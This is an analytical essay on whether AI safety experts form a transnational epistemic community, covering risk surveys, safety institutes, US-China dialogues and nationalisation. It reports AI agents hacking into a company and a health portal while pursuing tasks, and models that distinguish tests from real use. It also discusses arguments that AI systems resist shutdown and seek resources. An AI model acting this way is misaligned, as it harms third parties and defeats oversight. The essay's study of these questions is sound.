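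Working outside universities had some advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's drawbacks, though perhaps they lost some of its strengths too. Universities had given little attention to extinction from AI when the field began, so researchers might have had to wait a long time for established journals to take it up.

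AI safety experts do not fully agree on what the field is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that many researchers and organisations describe its aim in terms of catastrophes from future systems. They argue instead for the simple view that any project to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Critics of the narrower aim say it diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms.

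The AI safety field, narrowly defined, meets Haas's first criterion more clearly than the Algerian scientists in his Mediterranean case did. AI researchers in general share little more than the wish to avoid a disaster, which most other people share too.

### Agreement on causes

AI Impacts, a Californian research group, runs the largest survey of AI researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

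The survey is good evidence against the claim that only a small circle worries about extinction, because most respondents do not work on safety. It isn't conclusive, since only about 10 per cent of those invited replied and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

The survey is much weaker evidence of agreement. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Answers about timing also changed a great deal with the wording. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but on average they did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. An occupation is largely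 a set of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two dates should be 56 years apart. People with a settled account of how AI will develop would probably not give such different answers.

Two researchers can also give the same probability for different reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied such reasons by using language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, into premises. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about extinction. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs. The speakers disagreed mainly about causes and about what would happen next, and seldom about present facts.

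The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether the dangers of AI can be controlled. LeCun expects defences to follow each new danger, and he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models did most of the coding. But the result suggests that the safety field and its opponents largely share the value at stake and differ on Haas's second criterion, causal beliefs.

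Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which reports individual estimates of the probability of extinction from almost zero to near certainty, draws on a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field. Field found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They had therefore not considered and rejected the safety field's main causal argument, though they might still reject it if they knew it.

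When experts consider AI's harms more broadly, their main concerns vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. They asked each expert to choose three main concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8 per cent of experts chose them, about twice the share expected if they had chosen at random.

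The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The panel assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and apparently agreed more about this than about which danger was worst.

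The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, documents the disagreement among experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it. The January 2025 edition noted that some experts considered a loss of human control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition again describes wide disagreement on this point and reports that economists differ on whether new jobs will make up for those that AI eliminates. Like the climate panel, the report makes no policy recommendations.

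AI researchers as a whole therefore fail the second criterion, though the safety field partly meets it. Its members generally believe that developers cannot reliably give a powerful system the goals they intend or check which goals it has, and that competition leaves them less time to solve this. They disagree about how likely this is to end in disaster. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10 per cent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

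### What could be measured about ozone and cannot be measured about AI

The atmospheric scientists also disagreed, and their forecasts of ozone loss kept changing, but they were all arguing about the same quantities. In 1987, aircraft measurements in the ozone hole matched what the chlorine theory had predicted.

Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction in this way, because it has never happened and researchers would not be there to record it. Hinton said of the 10 per cent figure that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Experts can measure some of the steps that might lead to extinction, such as whether a model can find weaknesses in software, and they can study accidents. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, an American developer, hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while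 trying to solve a problem. The incident is direct evidence that agents can pursue a task by illegal means, but much weaker evidence on whether people could regain control of more capable systems, which is the question LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

Measurement is also less reliable for AI. Sampling the air does not change how chlorine reacts, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in real use.

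This does not rule out an agreement, since governments accepted the Montreal cuts before they had the strongest evidence. Litfin would expect a persuasive case for caution to work for AI as well. The difference might matter more after a first agreement. The ozone controls became stricter after Montreal partly because new readings kept supporting the scientists' claims. AI safety experts would need comparable evidence, such as tests that laboratories in several countries could repeat with the same result.

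### Standards of proof

AI safety researchers have adopted a demanding standard for tests. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research measures a system's average performance, whereas safety research has to show that the system will not do certain things even when someone tries to make it. Behaving well 99.9 per cent of the time would be impressive in most applications, but the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophe. Civil aircraft regulators face a similar problem and aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks AI safety cannot adopt such a figure, because the field lacks records of past failures and the systems keep changing.

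In practice the field often falls short of this idea. Navaie coded ten papers by hand as a trial for a larger study. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations in some detail, and four reported results for the worst case or for deliberate attacks. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true proportion of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. The measure also puts new work at a disadvantage, because other researchers can seldom replicate a result before it is published, although outside audits could be done by then.

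AI safety experts who accept the same standard of proof may be unable to apply it to the same evidence, partly because companies own the most capable models. A university researcher often can't examine a company's unreleased model or its training data, whereas outside scientists had the same ozone readings as DuPont's scientists.

International reviews can make up for some of this. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes the interim International AI Safety Report, written with contributions from scientists in 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. The report acknowledged the uncertainty of its findings and did not insist on one definition of AI safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who hold that past progress on climate change and biodiversity required shared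 scientific understanding. They recommend several reports with different contributors, because states have different priorities.

On the third criterion, AI safety experts share a method, trying hard to make a system fail, but do not yet agree on a threshold for deciding that a system has passed. The government seismologists of the 1980s had a much easier task because they needed only to agree on how to record and exchange data.

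### A common aim across borders

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the best-known and vaguest joint statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of people in an American national poll agreed with it. Agreement with the statement therefore cannot distinguish an expert community from the public, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

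AI researchers are divided on more specific questions. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, perhaps based on the same survey. Either result shows substantial support for slowing development, but a profession split almost evenly does not have a common policy enterprise.

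The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a smaller group of scientists for track-two talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from states whose governments may not be negotiating. They first met in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research on how states could verify one another's claims about their AI systems.

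These statements come closest to meeting Haas's fourth criterion, because they say what governments and developers should prevent and propose some ways to do it. But the organisers chose people who were likely to engage constructively, as *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) had recommended. That paper also recommended social events and confidential discussion, and cited the expert networks of nuclear arms control as a precedent. Agreement among people selected in this way shows that Chinese and Western scientists can share a policy aim, but not how many others share it.

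Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. These ties may limit what participants say in the meetings, but could also help them reach officials afterwards, as they helped Velikhov.

The Singapore Consensus involved more people but made more limited recommendations. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and researchers from several governments' AI safety institutes. They agreed on priorities for technical research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems in use. The document does not cover when governments should restrict AI development. The process resembles the early stage of the Mediterranean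 programme, when scientists shared methods before governments accepted limits, except that nobody has yet funded laboratories in every country to work on the agreed priorities.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Staff who publicly criticise their industry risk more than anonymous survey respondents, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction. The letter could be evidence of a transnational community only if people at Chinese developers backed the same aim.

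In September a group of researchers published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would do AI research and so produce better systems faster and faster. The question is more about causes than policy, and researchers in general disagree about it. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2 per cent thought AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years.

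Experts who agree on a joint aim also need work they can do together without alarming their governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in each of four research areas would make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm.

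| Area | What rivals might share | Main concern | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips or security, or a partner hides a flaw in the method | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Definitions of an AI incident, or rules for companies' safety plans | States promote standards that favour their own firms | Less difficult |
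| Infrastructure | Testing software or shared computers | A partner uses them to build stronger systems or tampers with them | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Tests reveal how to get more out of a model, or expose weapons or cyber secrets | More difficult |

The judgements are not absolute. A test for biased answers reveals little sensitive information, while research on checking computer chips could require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware. Similarly, in the nuclear cases, seismologists could share more than weapons designers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide one.

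These are the researchers' reasoned opinions, not measurements, and two of the main authors belonged to the Safe AI Forum, which organises the international dialogues. Scientists' existing behaviour provides some independent support. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

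The scientists in the dialogues partly meet the fourth criterion, because they agree on some limits and on research into verification. The safety field as a whole does not, because some of its members want to stop the development of advanced AI, while others work for the companies developing it and think they can make it safer.

### Signing a statement and changing a government's position

In Haas's theory, a joint statement matters only if it changes what some government wants. In May 2024 a US Senate working group published an AI policy plan that focused on innovation but included a section on guarding against risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took this section as a sign of the safety community's political relevance. But one section in a plan is a small result, and the senators had also heard from many other groups.

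Britain's approach to AI changed more visibly in 2023. In March the government published a plan for regulating AI that relied on existing regulators and stressed innovation. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced a summit, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

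The order of events fits Haas's account, but the visitors at the May meeting were company executives with commercial interests as well as concerns about safety. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and a summit was an easy way to show it. Internal papers from before and after May would help show whether ministers had come to believe the danger was real.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as an example of rivals acting together to reduce a risk, but do not credit experts with it. The United States had already adopted the principle in its own nuclear policy in 2022, so only China's public position was new. American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI in unofficial meetings since 2019, so they could have influenced the agreement. But China could also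 have accepted the principle because it gave up little by doing so and the agreement suited the summit.

In September 2024 a Chinese national committee on cybersecurity standards published a framework for AI safety that warned of systems copying themselves, acquiring resources and trying to take control from people. Six months earlier the scientists in Beijing had included self-copying and power-seeking among their red lines. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has taken part in the dialogues, also chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI. Haas would look for this combination of a published expert view, similar official wording afterwards, and a member of the network in an advisory post.

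The resemblance could have other causes. These dangers had appeared in research papers for years, so the drafters might have learned of them without the dialogues. China's 2017 plan for AI had already required that the technology remain safe and controllable. Chatham House notes that the Chinese government defines AI risks partly in terms of sovereignty and social stability, and the framework's warning about loss of control might reflect that older concern. The framework also came from a standards committee and was not binding.

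To show that the scientists made the difference, a historian would need drafts of the framework, a record of who proposed the passage on self-copying, and evidence that Chinese negotiators later asked other governments for similar limits. Chatham House warns that governments can co-opt independent experts or reinterpret their findings to suit themselves, which could also produce similar wording.

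## AI safety experts in government, and what nationalising developers would change

Several governments have hired AI safety experts since 2023, which already gives some evidence of how such experts fare as officials. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed early in 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington research centre CSIS, the institutes' jobs were to study how advanced AI systems fail, write guidance for companies, and test new models before release. The institutes depended on companies' goodwill, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, said that all the leading developers had promised to work with her staff on tests.

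### The institutes and their network

In May 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of AI safety institutes. Officials from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The American and British institutes were already working together, testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

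In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) considered what the network's members could safely share with one another. They saw little risk in sharing testing software, lists of which models to test, or a definition of an AI incident. They thought institutes might withhold details of how a company's model works, techniques for drawing out more of its capabilities, and the results of tests on cyberattacks. A developer might also refuse to let the British institute test a model if it knew that nine other members would see the results.

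Adan and colleagues also advised the network not to address how much risk is acceptable, because technical tests can't answer that question. The government seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 worked under a similar limit, and their group lasted twenty years. But a network that avoids this question can hardly have a common policy aim, the fourth of Haas's shared elements.

### New names and new priorities

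In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told staff to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech.

Kelly left the American institute the same month. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, but they also had to assess rival countries' AI systems and help resist foreign rules that the administration considered a burden on American firms. Some of them had helped found the international network, whose other members' governments might want such rules.

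CAISI then lost two directors in about three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites an April 2026 *Washington Post* report that officials had asked Collin Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who indicated that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. Only Burns's departure is evidence of political pressure, and officials apparently objected to his former employer, not his advice.

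In Britain, a similar background didn't prevent Jade Leung's appointment. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made her his adviser on AI. She was the institute's chief technology officer and had previously worked at OpenAI. Haas would expect an expert in her position to have more influence than one who only publishes reports, though a single appointment doesn't show that she changed any policy.

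The technical staff kept working together, but in a smaller group. In 2025 nine of the network's ten members tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, for leaks of private data, fraud and cyberattacks. The United States did not take part, but American and British staff still worked with each other. That September OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their products.

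In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists the United States as a member. The members have since concentrated on testing methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a meeting in Seoul and a joint document on how to test AI systems well.

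This gives some support to Cross's view that experts can sit inside government and remain a working group, but the support is weak because the staff carried on with subjects that both governments still wanted them to study. A harder test would be a case where a minister wanted the experts to drop a subject they considered essential. The closest example is the British institute's retreat from work on bias, but many AI safety experts had never made bias a priority, so they had little reason to resist.

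The American institute also has no basis in law to protect it from the next change of government. CSIS reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that asked Congress in October 2024 to establish it in law. Representative Jay Obernolte was still calling for this in July 2026. Haas expects experts' influence to last through the institutions they help to create, but a commerce secretary can rename or close this one.

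### China outside the network

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025, several Chinese universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, so it is unclear which Chinese official a British or American institute should contact.

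Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to hesitate over admitting the Chinese government. They proposed admitting particular Chinese scientists and university centres as associates or observers, who could join a working group without seeing everything. They also suggested that institutes might share methods for testing weapons risks only with countries that already exchange intelligence. Britain and the United States have such an arrangement with each other, but neither has one with China.

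Scientists from the institutes could still meet Chinese colleagues elsewhere, as they did when more than 100 experts agreed on research priorities in Singapore. But either side's government can block such meetings. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those people worked for private companies, so a government can restrict a developer's staff without owning the developer.

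### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has tried to bring experts from every region together in one body. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues warned that scientific agreement on AI would be hard to reach because AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national rivalry.

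In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in an individual capacity. Candidates apply through an open call, the secretary-general proposes a list balanced by region and sex, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The panel must produce a yearly report that informs policy without recommending any. Like the scientists who write the climate panel's reports, its members therefore have no official policy aim.

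The Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but her government did not prevent Americans from serving. The members included two professors from American universities and two Chinese experts, one from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one from the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

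Those two Americans do not need Washington's approval, because universities employ them. If an AI developer became a government agency, one of its scientists could still be formally eligible for the panel, which bars only UN staff. But her agency could refuse her the time, as NASA did in 2025 when its chief scientist missed the climate panel's meeting. The AI panel would then have to rely on people who had never seen the most capable models.

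### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he left chip export controls out of the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treats these exchanges as part of the countries' economic and trade consultations. That week in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the alert channel and to regular talks, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue after Trump's preferred name for AI.

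VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* explains what the channel would need to handle incidents such as an American company's AI agent breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks this would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes.

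Safety experts could therefore be useful to the dialogue, but the officials who speak for it work on finance and trade. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sat beside him. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that their departments had just helped draft new limits on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese scientist would have good reason to wonder whether American questions about testing were also meant to find out how far behind China was.

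Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But on the same day Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

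Experts may have influenced Bessent's proposal, since they had recommended incident reporting and tests before release for years. The timing suggests a simpler cause, the security breaches of that summer. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and VOA reports that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. Haas expects leaders to look for experts' ideas after a shock of this kind, so both explanations may be true. To show that experts mattered, a historian would need to find out who drafted the proposal and what they had been reading. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might be close to the most that the present relationship would allow.

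### Proposals for state control

By early December 2026 the American government had not nationalised an AI developer, but it had taken several steps towards closer involvement. On 4 October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) names the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He opposes a pause in development and calls AI a national security issue.

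The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under his charter, the intelligence chief must work within existing legal powers when he recommends better responses to incidents, so a government takeover of developers is unlikely, though he might prefer a larger role for secret agencies.

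The government can also put pressure on developers without owning them. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The 1950 law lets the president direct private industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would go much further and run a secret AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers in a secure building.

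Other people want nationalisation for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that rich owners should not control. He objects to Anthropic proposing its own threshold for government intervention, a model able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He unfairly describes this as permission to harm the first 50, but he has a point about who should set the number. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, prefers a civilian model, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress set up this public power company after rejecting Henry Ford's bid to lease a government dam and factories. Kim reports that some advocates would settle for a golden share, which lets a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk.

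Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people demand political control of every major new communications technology, always on similar grounds of safety and security. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for letting the federal government take stakes in private companies. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without taking a seat on its board. A similar stake in an AI developer need not change much for its safety researchers, who would still work for the company and could publish whatever it allowed.

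A full takeover would probably need Congress's approval. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks even strong safety rules will be hard to enact. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but overriding a president's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. He thinks both parties are more likely to support narrower measures, perhaps including legal protection for AI company staff who report dangers.

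The companies are asking for something between today's voluntary system and state ownership. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay published on 30 November for compulsory audits, outside evaluators inside each company and a government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that such rules suit large companies, which can afford them more easily than small ones can.

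### The rules for scientists who know secrets

Scientists can work for a government and still publish. Staff at the British institute write papers and attend conferences after routine checks by their employer. The strict rules apply to people with access to secrets. American rules are a useful guide because most of them are public and several of the largest developers are American.

A scientist needs a clearance before joining a secret project. Investigators can spend months checking her finances, foreign relatives, travel and past. Even with a clearance, she may see only what her job requires, a rule known as "need to know". A 1995 presidential order limits clearances to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have special skills. A study of a leading AI conference in 2022 by the research group MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had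 taken their first degree in China, against 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those educated in China have since become citizens, but a secret project would probably still lose part of its safety staff before it began.

Officials who see the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to submit later writing on related subjects for approval, and this obligation can last for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings, although the government had not claimed in the case that the book revealed any secrets.

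A 2017 directive from the director of national intelligence requires people with clearances to report private trips abroad in advance and get approval. They must also report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information. Their agency separately decides whether to send them abroad for work. Congress can add its own limits, and since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on joint projects with China without a special certification.

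The government's strongest power over a dissenting scientist is to withdraw their security clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer. In 1988 the Supreme Court decided that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot judge whether an agency was right to deny a clearance. Scientists can appeal within the agency, but they may lose their jobs without any outside body examining the reasons. Federal law forbids officials to use clearances to punish people who report wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but it doesn't protect a scientist who gives secrets to a newspaper.

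British law is harsher in one respect. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, staff of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose any information from their work without authority, even when the disclosure does no harm. Ministers can extend this rule by written notice to other people whose work is connected with those services, which could include some staff of a nationalised laboratory in London.

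### How the rules would affect one researcher

A hypothetical researcher, an American citizen, works for a private AI developer and studies whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In a typical year she publishes three papers. Two use models that anyone can download, and the third uses her employer's most capable unreleased model. She speaks to a colleague at the British institute every two weeks. She attends a workshop in Singapore with Chinese scientists, one of whom is a close friend from graduate school. She also signs an open letter that asks governments to slow development.

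The state then takes over her employer and makes its most capable models secret. She keeps the same desk and the same research question.

| Rule | Would stop | Would delay | Would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance and need to know | Showing results from the secret models to anyone without clearance | Her start on the project, until investigators finish | Research on models that anyone can download |
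| Review before publication | The paper on the most capable model | The other two papers, and her talks and articles | Reading other people's published work |
| Reporting of foreign contacts | Nothing directly, though she may drop a friendship to avoid trouble | Nothing | Ordinary professional talk about public research |
| Approval of foreign travel | The Singapore workshop, if her agency refuses | Other trips | Workshops at home |
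| Loss of clearance | All her secret work, and probably her job | Any later post that needs a clearance | Her right to state opinions that reveal no secrets |

Delay can have the same effect as a ban. If the reviewers take 45 days to approve one of her papers on a public model and the workshop's deadline is 30 days away, she misses it by 15 days, even if they change nothing. Her private employer also checked her papers before the takeover, and might have stopped the third one to protect its trade secrets. The state's rules therefore add to limits she already knows, and the biggest change is that she could go to prison for breaking them.

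Nationalisation would affect some of her foreign contacts more than others. Britain and the United States already exchange secret intelligence, so her British colleague might get access to the project. The two of them could then discuss results that her old employer would never have let her share. She could tell her Chinese friend less than before, and would have to report the friendship. This fits the prediction that secrecy splits a transnational community, except that the community would probably split between groups of allies rather than between single countries.

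Officials could also object to her open letter. She could probably sign a similar one as a private citizen if it revealed no secrets. But the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so she could be denied a promotion for a memo to her director that criticised the project's safety tests.

The secrecy rules do not determine her conclusions. If she represented her government in talks with China, she might also have to follow instructions, like the French scientists who telephoned Paris during the Mediterranean negotiations. A scientist can work under either limit without the other. The government seismologists had few secrets but represented their states, while a weapons designer may know many secrets and never attend a negotiation.

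### Arguments for and against the state as employer

Officials could ask a safety researcher employed by the state to help write the American position for the dialogue with China, and that position would commit the government. At a private developer, she can persuade her chief executive to delay a model, but that doesn't bind his competitors. Haas thinks experts need government posts because governments have often ignored a consensus that reached them only from outside. CSIS adds that government institutes are free of the financial interest that has led people to question companies' safety work.

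Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. Wiblin considers it possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them, and so has fuller access to the most capable American models than the American government does. If so, secrecy would be keeping evidence more from China's independent scientists than from its government. But the risk of theft is a reason for better security, which a law could require of private companies, and it doesn't show that the state must employ the researchers.

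Other writers doubt that a single state project would be safer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American race for superintelligence on the model of the Manhattan Project would alarm China and invite sabotage. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue against merging Western developers into one project, partly because it would put too much power in too few hands. Their argument also applies to safety experts. A researcher who loses a dispute at one developer can now move to another, but a single national project would leave her no alternative in her own country.

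The freedom to resign in public is probably the most valuable thing she would lose. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had left the previous month and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. A company can therefore punish people who leave too, but OpenAI did so mainly by threatening their money. Press coverage was enough to make it drop such agreements, whereas publicity did not save Snepp's earnings.

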